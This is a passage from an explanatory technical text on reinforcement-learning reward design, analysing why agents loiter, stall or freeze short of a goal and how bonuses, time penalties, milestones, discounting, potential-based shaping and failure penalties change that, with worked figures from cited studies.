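per step, where d is the distance to the target in metres and ψ the heading error in radians. At 3 centimetres, with PPO's typical heading error of 24 degrees, this comes to about 1.69 per arm, or 3.4 for both. Under the break-even rule from the previous section, the bonus must exceed this income divided by 1 − γ. PPO's discount factor was 0.99, which gives a required bonus of about 337, more than the 300 on offer. At SAC's discount factor of 0.97, the required bonus is only about 112. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu do not calculate these figures, which are estimates that leave out the small penalties.

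With a discount factor of 0.99, the comparison is too close to settle. The required bonus falls to about 300 at 4 centimetres, and to about 275 at PPO's median final distance of 4.7 centimetres. The recorded returns also suggest a reward below 3.4 per step. PPO's return of 1,424 averages 2.5 per step over the reported median episode length of 569 steps. That length is hard to reconcile with the rule that failed episodes run to 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the average would be 1.4. So PPO may have found the best policy for its discounted reward, or it may have missed a slightly better one.

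### Reward, discount or data reuse

Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu ran three control experiments on PPO's failure, each with a single seed. In the first, they retrained PPO with SAC's discount factor of 0.97. By the estimate above, this made the bonus worth well over twice as much as endless hovering, but the success rate was 4 percent, against 10 percent for the same seed at 0.99. This is good evidence that learning got stuck, because hovering was clearly not the best policy at 0.97.

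More training did not help much either. One PPO run levelled off at 15 to 22 percent by 16 million steps. Another, using what was considered the best configuration, reached only 1 percent after 50 million. These results differ so much that a single run can establish little.

The last control used a potential-based reward, which rewards progress towards the target and gives nothing for staying put. SAC's success rate fell from 84 to 54 percent and PPO's from 10 percent to zero. Removing the reward for hovering was therefore not enough to make PPO succeed. But the new reward also made the task harder for SAC, so the experiment does not show that PPO would fail under every sensible reward.

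The original reward can also drop when an arm enters the success region and switches to the heading reward, an effect that these controls do not isolate. With a heading error of 24 degrees, the formula gives about 1.8 per step just outside a 2.5-centimetre boundary but only about 0.6 just inside. An arm that finishes earns nothing more for closeness or heading, and the robot loses 0.1 per step until the other arm finishes. The policy has to get through this drop to reach the bonus. SAC did so quickly, and its two arms typically finished 8 steps apart. PPO's gap was 77 steps, even in the few episodes where both arms finished. About half of PPO's episodes brought both grippers within 5 centimetres of their targets, but only 14.8 percent ever had both arms finished at once.

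Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu conclude that the main cause is how each algorithm uses its data. PPO soon discards a rare success, while SAC's replay buffer keeps it available for many updates. This is plausible and fits the way attempts at the kerb gradually stop. But no experiment varied data reuse on its own, for instance by giving SAC a very small buffer. The two algorithms also differed in network size, exploration and value estimation, and the researchers tuned each by hand.

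A replay buffer is not sufficient. DDPG has one and still failed on most Mountain Car trials. When Colas and colleagues filled that buffer with varied experience from their reward-blind search, DDPG improved slightly but still did worse than the search alone. The agent in the grid with the +5 pit used Q-learning, which is also off-policy, but had never reached the goal.

Exploration is another possible explanation. In the space-robot study, SAC automatically adjusted the size of its bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are, while PPO had a small fixed bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that PPO, when used to choose the parameters of a search algorithm, settled too early on a poor policy under a simple reward, and that an entropy bonus helped it keep exploring. In *POPE* (2026), however, an entropy bonus made a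 language model's outputs on hard reasoning problems much more random without making many more problems solvable.

Entropy can itself make a policy over-cautious. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) presents a toy task with a choice between two states. In the good state, one-tenth of the possible actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The best policy enters the good state and chooses only actions that give a reward of 1.

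SAC learns to enter the bad state instead. Actions in this task range from −1 to 1, and the weight on entropy is 1. In the bad state, the policy can choose evenly from the whole range, which earns an entropy bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, and brings the total to −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. In the good state, it must stay within a range of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most ln 0.2, or −1.61, so the total is at best 1 − 1.61 = −0.61, lower than in the bad state. PPO found the right policy in this task. Zhang and colleagues also report that SAC always failed to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path under realistic dynamics, while PPO could learn to do it. SAC's success with the space robot is therefore no reason to expect off-policy learning or an entropy bonus to prevent hovering in general.

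### Stalling at a mediocre outcome

Scarce data is not the only way to get stuck. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that policy-gradient learning can stall even with exact gradients, which take every possible output into account. Their model covers a single prompt with a fixed set of outputs. In the simplest version, the outputs share no features, so raising the logit of one leaves the other logits unchanged. The logit of output y then changes at the rate

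π(y) × A(y)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and A(y) its advantage. A good but improbable output therefore gains ground slowly, however large its advantage.

In the paper's example, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.01 for the best output and 0.20 for the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.62, so the advantage (reward minus average reward) is 1.62 for the best output and 1.42 for the mediocre one. Multiplying each advantage by its output's probability gives growth rates of 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's probability grows more than 17 times as fast, which lowers the probability of everything else, including the best output. Once the policy produces the mediocre output most of the time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The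 best output then has an advantage of only 0.2 and an even smaller probability than at the start.

If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre output's advantage becomes slightly negative, and only the best output gains probability. This error speeds up learning. If the best output starts with probability p, the policy becomes nearly optimal in time of order 1/p at most, whereas without the error it needs time of order p^(−14/13) or more just to leave the mediocre output. The gap grows without limit as p shrinks, but these bounds omit constant factors, so they can't be used to predict how long a particular run will stall.

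Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect on learning |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad output |
| A bad output that is common at the start scores above the starting average but below the best one | Harmful, because the policy may stall there |
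| An output that is not the best gets a wrong score below the starting average | Benign, because it generally gains no probability |
| An output that the starting policy hardly ever produces gets a wrong score | Benign, because it barely affects the updates |
| A mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial, because the policy does not stall there |

Hovering fits the second row. It leaves the task undone, it is much easier for an untrained policy than finishing, and the reward for closeness makes it score higher than the average attempt. As with waiting at the kerb, whether the policy learns to do it depends on the policy's average score at the start. The same reward function can therefore leave one policy stuck and train another successfully, so a fixed ranking of episodes is not enough to predict which will happen.

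Whether the policy gets stuck depends partly on how similar the outputs are. If the best and mediocre outputs share features, learning the mediocre one can also make the best one more probable, and the policy need not stall. If their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output. This helps explain why rewards for partial progress often work. A delivery robot that learns to drive towards the door is practising part of the delivery, but standing still at the kerb doesn't teach it how to cross the road.

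Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

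In some runs with an easy and a hard constraint, however, the model learnt both under partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward. This would be expected if complete successes were too rare to sample. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which training worked best when it started with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

The theory is less reliable for choosing between learned reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of people. In a test of this use, four language models were each trained with 13 reward models to measure how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the language model's improvement. Ignoring errors that are unlikely to do harm under the theory usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The analysis identifies a real way for learning to get stuck, but a designer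 still has to run the training to find out whether it happens.

### Caution that comes from the data

In every case so far, the policy could have tried the better behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning it cannot, because it trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes. An offline algorithm may badly overestimate the value of an action that the recordings hardly cover, and it cannot test the action to correct the estimate. Many algorithms therefore use pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate. The resulting policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value is high.

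Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain 1,000 waits with an average return of 0 and 4 crossings with an average return of 8. An algorithm might subtract 20 ÷ √n from each average, where n is the number of examples. Waiting then scores about −0.6 and crossing scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot waits. With 100 recorded crossings at the same average, crossing would score 6 and the robot would cross. The reward function is the same in both cases and gives crossing the higher return.

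Pessimism can influence behaviour more than the reward does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards (zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards). In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards often beat the policy that collected the data, and in a few cases they beat the policy trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

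The explanation combines pessimism with the way people record data. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings tend to be the good ones. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to anything outside the recordings, including whatever might follow a fall. It therefore favours behaviour it can continue without leaving the data. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward among policies that stay within the recorded situations. If nearly all of these policies are good, the choice of reward makes little difference.

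The same effect can even counteract an incentive to loiter. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked successful recordings as complete and cut off failed ones after 500 steps. Under the random and negated rewards, the long failures generally had much higher returns than the successes. Two of the more pessimistic algorithms still learnt to finish the tasks, in most cases at least about as often as a policy that imitated the recordings. These algorithms treated a completed task as a state that could continue forever, whereas the data didn't show what would happen after a failed recording was cut off.

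This protection depends on the data. When the recordings came from many different policies, an agent could behave well or badly while staying within them, and agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true one. The effect also largely disappeared in a running task where every recording had the same length, and agents with wrong rewards usually did no better there than imitation. Li and colleagues warn that the bias in the data can also conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. This could happen if the operators who made the recordings nearly always kept the robot at the kerb.

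Earlier in 2023, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* had found that replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant did no harm on many standard offline data sets. Good results on those data sets are therefore weak evidence that a reward is good. In response, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new data sets on which a policy could not easily succeed through survival instinct alone. On many of these tasks, existing methods for learning rewards from people's preferences failed even with a lot of feedback.

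More varied recordings can reduce unwanted caution if the reward is right. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained offline algorithms to schedule jobs and found an advantage in data from random schedules, which show the results of many different choices. The advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward did not match the objective. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results, since the reward has more influence on the learned behaviour when the data covers more choices.

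Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, questioned whether offline learning needs pessimism. Their first example is a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always picks the machine it has seen, even if the other pays more. Their alternative trains an agent across many world models that are consistent with the data. At test time, the agent briefly tries the unseen machine and then settles on the better one. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent when the unseen machine is worse, and clearly more when it is better.

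Across 33 more realistic data sets, their method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. Avoiding the unknown makes sense when the recordings come from an expert, but it does more harm when they mostly show a robot standing at the kerb. Li and colleagues suggest retraining with deliberately wrong rewards to find out how much of a policy's caution comes from the data. If a robot still waits at the kerb when the reward is zero everywhere, changing the reward may not get it to cross the road.

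## Making completion worth more than waiting

When waiting yields too high a return relative to completing the task, a designer can adjust the reward in several ways. Each change also affects how other outcomes compare, such as a slow success and a quick crash, so it makes sense to recalculate the returns after each adjustment.

### A larger terminal bonus

The most direct change is a larger terminal bonus, a one-time reward for completing the task. To make finishing at once better than loitering, the bonus has to exceed the per-step reward near the goal divided by 1 − γ. A larger bonus doesn't help a policy that never completes the task. It also lowers the success rate at which attempting the task breaks even. With a delivery bonus of 100 and a fall penalty of 20, a robot gains reward on average even if it falls in four of five attempts.

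*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. The robot receives +500 for reaching the goal, −500 for a crash and −100 for a minor collision. Small per-step rewards for moving and turning discourage it from freezing. The penalties outweigh these motion rewards, and the paper describes them as large enough for safety to dominate. But if every attempt ended in either an escape or a crash, the robot would still gain on average from trying at any success rate above 50 percent.

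A robot that drives in circles also collects the rewards for motion. With γ at 0.99, circling forever would be worth more than an immediate reward of 500 only if it earned more than 5 per step. At 0.999, that threshold would fall to 0.5 per step.

### Time penalties

A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount k on every step. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted total is

−k(1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ) = −k ÷ (1 − γ) + γⁿ × k ÷ (1 − γ)

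The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is the value of a bonus of k ÷ (1 − γ) at the end of the episode. A time penalty therefore ranks policies exactly as a bonus for ending the episode in any way would. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.05 per step is equivalent to a bonus of 5, whether the episode ends in a delivery, a fall or a return to the depot.

If success is the only way to end the episode, this is what the designer wants. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) used two such rewards on a version of Mountain Car. One gave 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the other subtracted 1 on every step before the goal. The discount factor was 0.98, so by the formula above the step penalty is equivalent to a goal reward of 50, minus a constant. The two rewards therefore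 rank all policies identically, and any difference in results must come from learning.

Zhou and colleagues made the task harder by extending the valley on the side away from the goal, and trained 2,048 cars per setting. With only the goal reward, randomly returning the car to its starting point at a moderate rate helped it find the goal more often and learn sooner. With the step penalty, these resets made little difference, and the most frequent ones were slightly harmful. They conclude that exploration was no longer the main obstacle, because the penalty gives the learner a signal on every step. One likely reason is that the value estimates start near zero, so each penalty makes the actions already tried look worse than the untried ones.

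In the version of Mountain Car described earlier, the penalty for acceleration had the opposite effect because the car could avoid it by staying still. A step penalty applies whether or not the car moves. But the new study does not show how much faster the step penalty is, because it tuned the learning rate, exploration and network updates separately for each reward and compared reset rates only within each reward. In the standard, shallower valley, the car found the goal reliably, and resets did not help with either reward.

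### When a crash costs less than a slow success

Time penalties become dangerous when an episode can also end in failure. Suppose the delivery robot receives 10 for a delivery, −20 for a fall and −0.2 for every step, and rewards are not discounted.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast crossing in 20 steps | 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 6 |
| Slow crossing in 200 steps | 10 − 0.2 × 200 | −30 |
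| Fall on step 5 | −20 − 0.2 × 5 | −21 |

The fast crossing is still the best policy. But a robot that can only cross slowly, as a beginner might, gets a higher return by falling off the kerb at once. With a bonus B, a fall penalty C, a success after n steps and a fall after m, the fall becomes the cheaper outcome when

k > (B + C) ÷ (n − m)

which here is 30 ÷ 195, or about 0.15. With γ = 0.99 the threshold rises to about 0.25, because discounting reduces the later time penalties. A cautious designer can keep k below (B + C) ÷ N, where N is the episode limit. Without discounting, even the slowest success then earns more than an immediate fall.

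A designer cannot judge an idle penalty without knowing the discount factor. In the driving simulator in *SceneFactory* (2026), a car loses 0.05 for every step it spends below 1 metre per second, 6 for a collision and 10 for a crash such as tipping over. An episode can last 1,500 steps at 30 steps per second. Without discounting, a car that stands still throughout loses 75, and one that stops for more than four seconds loses more than it would in a collision. With γ = 0.99, even an endless stop loses only 5. With γ = 0.995 it loses 10, so a long wait is again penalised more than a collision. Other terms reward progress and penalise getting too close to other vehicles, so these figures do not show that the trained cars collide on purpose.

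### Milestones instead of repeated income

A milestone is a one-time reward for completing part of the task, such as picking up a key. It can guide a policy towards a distant goal without rewarding it for staying where it is. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked language models to write reward functions for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learnt to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

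With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves forward on two steps out of three collects a discounted total of about 1.3, more than the puzzle's own reward for reaching the goal, which is at most 1. A milestone reward would have been given only once. On the same puzzle, carefully tuned human-written rewards achieved 100 percent success, compared with 2.3 percent for the goal reward alone. On a puzzle with four rooms and no intermediate tasks, human-written rewards did worse than the goal reward alone, with 17.7 percent success against 27.2 percent.

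The reward function must track which milestones it has already rewarded, or the agent can drop the key and pick it up again to collect the same reward. Wang and colleagues used reward functions that keep this record for one episode. They also point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the policy learns to take. A milestone before a dangerous stretch adds no incentive to finish once the robot has reached it, because the robot keeps the bonus whether it goes on or stops.

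Another way to stop an agent from gaining by collecting reward repeatedly is to score each episode by its highest single reward instead of the total. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained an agent to search for dangerous situations around a mobile robot. The agent kept creating medium-risk situations to accumulate reward, and ending such episodes early reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. After switching to the maximum reward, the researchers found no more cases of this behaviour, and the agent caused more collisions of more varied kinds.

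### Where the episode ends

Ending the episode at success cuts off any rewards the policy would have received afterwards. This penalizes finishing if the remaining per-step rewards are positive and rewards it if they are negative. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two tasks in which an agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so the agent should stay in the first and leave in the second. An algorithm that gets only one of them right may have a built-in preference for long or short episodes, which can look like skill on tasks where it happens to fit the goal.

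The episode limit can also make standing still the best policy. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers rewards that encourage simulated pedestrians to use little energy. In its energy formula, walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing. A pedestrian 30 seconds from the goal at that speed therefore saves energy by standing still if the episode lasts less than 60 seconds. A longer limit would remove the problem but slow down training, so the paper adds a penalty for failing to finish.

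*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) calculates such a penalty exactly. Its policy receives a reward of −1 for each call to a slow simulator and may make at most L calls. Without a further penalty, it could get the maximum return of 0 by making no calls and never finishing. An unfinished episode with l calls therefore receives an additional reward of −(L − l) − 1. If L is 50 and the policy has made 10 calls, this additional reward is −41 and the total is −51, one below the worst finished episode. Discounting would weaken the guarantee that finishing scores higher, because the penalty comes at the end of the episode. Every unfinished episode also gets the same total, so a policy that never finishes cannot learn which attempt came closest.

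A short episode limit can help exploration by ending hopeless attempts. In a grid task, Zhou and colleagues returned the agent to its start at fixed intervals, which works much like an episode limit. At the best interval, this sped up learning more than random resets did. When the intervals were too short, the benefit dropped sharply because the resets also interrupted attempts that would have reached the goal.

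### Discounting and the robots that waited

Lowering the discount factor reduces the value of waiting indefinitely, but it also reduces the value of a distant goal. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best routes past a cliff where wind could push the agent over the edge. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 100 for falling. With a lower discount factor, the best route was a longer detour away from the cliff, because discounting shrank the distant goal reward relative to the penalty for a nearby fall. Changing the discount factor hardly affected learning speed.

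Discounting can also encourage procrastination. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away. Each episode lasted 6 seconds, and the task reward depended only on the robot's position during the last second, so the robot could choose its own path and speed. Small penalties throughout the episode discouraged high torques, collisions and jerky motion.

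The robots learnt to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment, because walking brings more penalties than standing and discounting makes later penalties count for less. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps per second with γ = 0.99, and gets the same task reward whether it walks steadily for 5 seconds or waits for 3 seconds and then runs for 2. Walking at a penalty of 0.02 per step gives a total discounted penalty of 1.84. Waiting and then running at 0.06 per step gives only 0.84, although the undiscounted total is higher, at 6 instead of 5.

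Rudin and colleagues added a stalling penalty of −1 for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than 0.5 metres from the target. The penalty does not apply to a robot resting at the target, or to one that slows down on a difficult stretch without stopping. However, a robot can also avoid the penalty by creeping along just above the speed threshold. The paper does not report how much waiting remained, or how the robots would have performed without the penalty.

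It does compare the delayed task reward with two alternatives, a reward for position throughout the episode and a reward for following a speed command. These are the hardest terrains that each policy crossed with 95 percent success in simulation:

| Terrain | Speed command | Position throughout | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of stairs | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
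| Depth of pit | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

This is good evidence for leaving the robot free to slow down and prepare for a jump. But the delayed reward made training less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. The critic had trouble predicting a reward that came so late and only if the robot had not fallen. The researchers therefore used larger batches and shorter episodes. They also rewarded movement towards the target early in training and removed this reward once the task reward reached half its maximum. If the reward window was too short, the robot learnt to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment instead of stopping properly.

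*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the delayed reward for a robot that has to cope with obstacles it cannot see. The robot receives a constant penalty on every step unless it is close to the target. Because this penalty applies to walking as well as waiting, it encourages the robot to arrive early, but it also gives the robot an incentive to fall and escape further penalties. A separate penalty for falls counteracts that incentive. The trained robots reached the target in more than 80 percent of episodes even when every obstacle or pit was invisible. The paper compares different sensors and networks but does not vary the reward terms.

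### Potential-based shaping

A reward for progress towards the goal can itself cause loitering. In a lecture, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point every time it goes forward and back. In 1998, designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point.

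Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of these additions is

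[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state along the way. The sum therefore telescopes, meaning that everything cancels except the two ends:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best policy and the differences in return between policies are unchanged. Riding in a circle gains nothing overall, although some steps may earn a positive reward. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward of this kind can change the best policy in some environment.

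Suppose the delivery robot has a potential Φ of 0 at the kerb and 8 at the customer's door, with γ = 0.99. A robot that waits at the door receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 8 − 8 = −0.08 per step. If the designer used the potential itself as the reward, it would receive 8 per step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between rewarding the current level of Φ and rewarding an increase in Φ for a walking humanoid.

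The rule about endings is easy to break. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Φ must also be zero when an episode stops at its time limit. Otherwise, a robot still waiting at the door after 100 steps keeps a discounted reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 8, or about 2.9, for an unfinished delivery.

The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot correct a bad task reward. If loitering was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterward, and Müller and Kudenko show that the incentive to finish has to come from the original reward. The guarantee does not cover learning speed either. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that it concerns which policies are best, not how a learner reaches them. The 1999 experiments found much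 faster learning with good potentials, but in the dual-arm study a potential-based reward lowered the success rates of both algorithms.

Part of the explanation is that shaping works like initial guesses. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include Φ. The result applies to simple value-based methods, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

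Müller and Kudenko tested how the agent's initial value estimates affect learning on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the ideal potential, the true value of each state, which makes the shaped reward zero for every best action and negative for every other action. The agent learnt quickly when all initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, but it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1. The agent tries every action if its estimates start too high, and it can repeat the first poor action it tries if they start too low.

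Slow progress can produce a negative shaping reward. When the potential is positive, the shaping reward is negative unless a step raises Φ by at least Φ(s)(1 − γ) ÷ γ. Near the door this minimum is about 0.08, so a robot that raises Φ by less than that in a step gets a negative shaping reward even though it is moving in the right direction.

### A biped in a maze

One recent design combines several of these terms. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, used PPO to train a navigator that steers a simulated 25-centimetre robot through an S-shaped maze. A separate policy does the walking. The navigator trained in a simplified two-dimensional simulation with this reward:

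| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Progress through ten waypoints | 50 in total for the whole maze |
| Reaching the goal | 100, once |
| Moving forward | 0.02 per step |
| Touching a wall | −0.5 per step |
| Turning | Down to −0.0075 per step |

The waypoints follow the maze's known solution. Singh and Makhabel explain that rewarding straight-line closeness to the goal makes the robot press against the nearest wall. The progress term resembles potential-based shaping but omits γ, and the robot keeps the reward at the end. The motion bonus discourages the robot from standing still to avoid wall penalties. Singh and Makhabel kept the wall penalty moderate because a stronger one could stop the robot from learning to pass through the gaps, while a weaker one could let it scrape along the walls. The penalty for one step in contact with a wall equals the reward for advancing through 1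 percent of the maze.

With γ = 0.99 and a typical solution of about 350 steps, the goal bonus of 100 is worth only about 3 at the entrance. Walking forever without progress would earn about 2. The progress reward, spread evenly over the route, is worth about 14, so it probably provides most of the early guidance.

The navigator solved the maze in all of its last 100 evaluation episodes in the simplified simulation, touching a wall on fewer than 5 percent of steps. It also solved the maze in all seven runs with the full simulated robot. The abstract gives a mean time of 43.3 seconds for the trained navigator, but the results table lists those times under a hand-coded navigator, which also solved all seven runs. No test used a physical robot.

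No experiment tests the goal bonus, the motion bonus or the wall penalty separately. The experiments that remove parts of the training cover only the walking policy. The results show that this combination can solve one fixed maze, but they don't show that the moderate wall penalty was necessary or that the motion bonus prevented freezing.

### Choosing and checking a change

A bad change to the reward often shows up as a shift in episode length or in how episodes end, so designers should record both alongside the success rate.

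| Lever | Intended effect | How it can fail | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger terminal bonus | Finishing earns more than loitering | Poor odds become acceptable, or the policy never reaches the bonus | More risky attempts, or no change at all |
| Time penalty | Waiting becomes costly | Any quick ending becomes attractive | Shorter episodes with more crashes or exits |
| One-time milestone | Guides the policy without repeated income | The policy collects it again or stops after it | Repeated pick-ups, or attempts that stall at the same stage |
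| Ending at success | Stops the episode once the task is complete | Finishing cuts off positive rewards | Hovering just short of success |
| Lower discount factor | Endless loitering loses value | The distant goal loses value too | Long detours or no attempt at distant goals |
| Shorter episode limit | Cuts off loitering and hopeless attempts | Slow successes no longer fit | Many episodes that time out near the goal |
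| Penalty for not finishing | Unfinished episodes score worst | All failures score the same | Flat returns with no successes |
| Potential-based shaping | Rewards progress without changing the best policy | Φ is not zero at a timeout, or the initial estimates mislead the learner | Waiting at high-potential states, or slow learning |

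## Penalising harm without freezing the policy

A penalty for falls or collisions must be large enough that careful behaviour scores better than reckless behaviour, but small enough that careful behaviour still scores better than waiting. Suppose the delivery robot can cross the road quickly, with 80 percent success, or carefully, with 95 percent success and an extra penalty of 3 for time and effort. A delivery earns a reward of 10, a fall incurs a penalty of C, and waiting earns zero.

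| Option | Return | C = 5 | C = 20 | C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick crossing | 8 − 0.2C | 7 | 4 | −32 |
| Careful crossing | 6.5 − 0.05C | 6.25 | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crossing carefully is the best option only when the penalty C is between 10 and 130. For a beginner that succeeds in 70 percent of careful crossings and 50 percent of quick ones, waiting already scores best once C exceeds 13.3.

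### Thresholds for a fixed penalty

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied how large a penalty for failure needs to be. They call a state viable if the system can avoid failure forever from there. From any other state, the system eventually fails whatever it does. For deterministic systems in which the time to this unavoidable failure is bounded, they proved that a finite threshold penalty exists. With any penalty above this threshold, every policy that is best under the penalised reward avoids failure from every viable state and is also the best of the policies that never fail.

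In their simplest example, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off, and pays a penalty on hitting the floor. The threshold penalty is

p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) e^(T/τ) − τ

where L is the length of the shelf, v the robot's speed, T the duration of the fall, and τ the time horizon that the discounting sets. With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time and 39 for a fall lasting 3. It grows exponentially because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which here means leaving the shelf.

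How large the penalty must be also depends on the rest of the reward. For a simulated satellite that had to reach a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target. A reward for being near the target position at any speed raised the threshold to 111, and one that penalised high speed and thrust raised it to 136. A designer who needs a very large penalty may do better to look for the reward term that makes failure attractive.

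The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, yet the delivery robot stops crossing when the penalty exceeds 130. The results differ because the theorem covers deterministic systems, while every crossing in the example carries some risk. Waiting is the only way to rule out a fall, so a large enough penalty makes it the best policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that even in deterministic systems a very large penalty can hamper exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

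Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for random outcomes. They define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their Minmax penalty sets the reward for entering such a state just below

min( R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D ÷ K )

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The controllability K is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending. The penalty must be larger when episodes are long or when the agent has little control over the outcome.

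In the paper's example, an agent can walk to a goal in two steps or into an unsafe state in one, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without an extra penalty, the agent gets a higher return by entering the unsafe state. Here R_min = −1, R_max = 0, D = 2 and K = 1, so the threshold is −2, the return from walking to the goal. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.25, K falls to 0.5 and the formula gives −4. Comparing the returns of the two actions directly gives a threshold of only −2.33. The formula's penalty is therefore sufficient in this case but larger than necessary, although the paper presents the formula as an exact bound.

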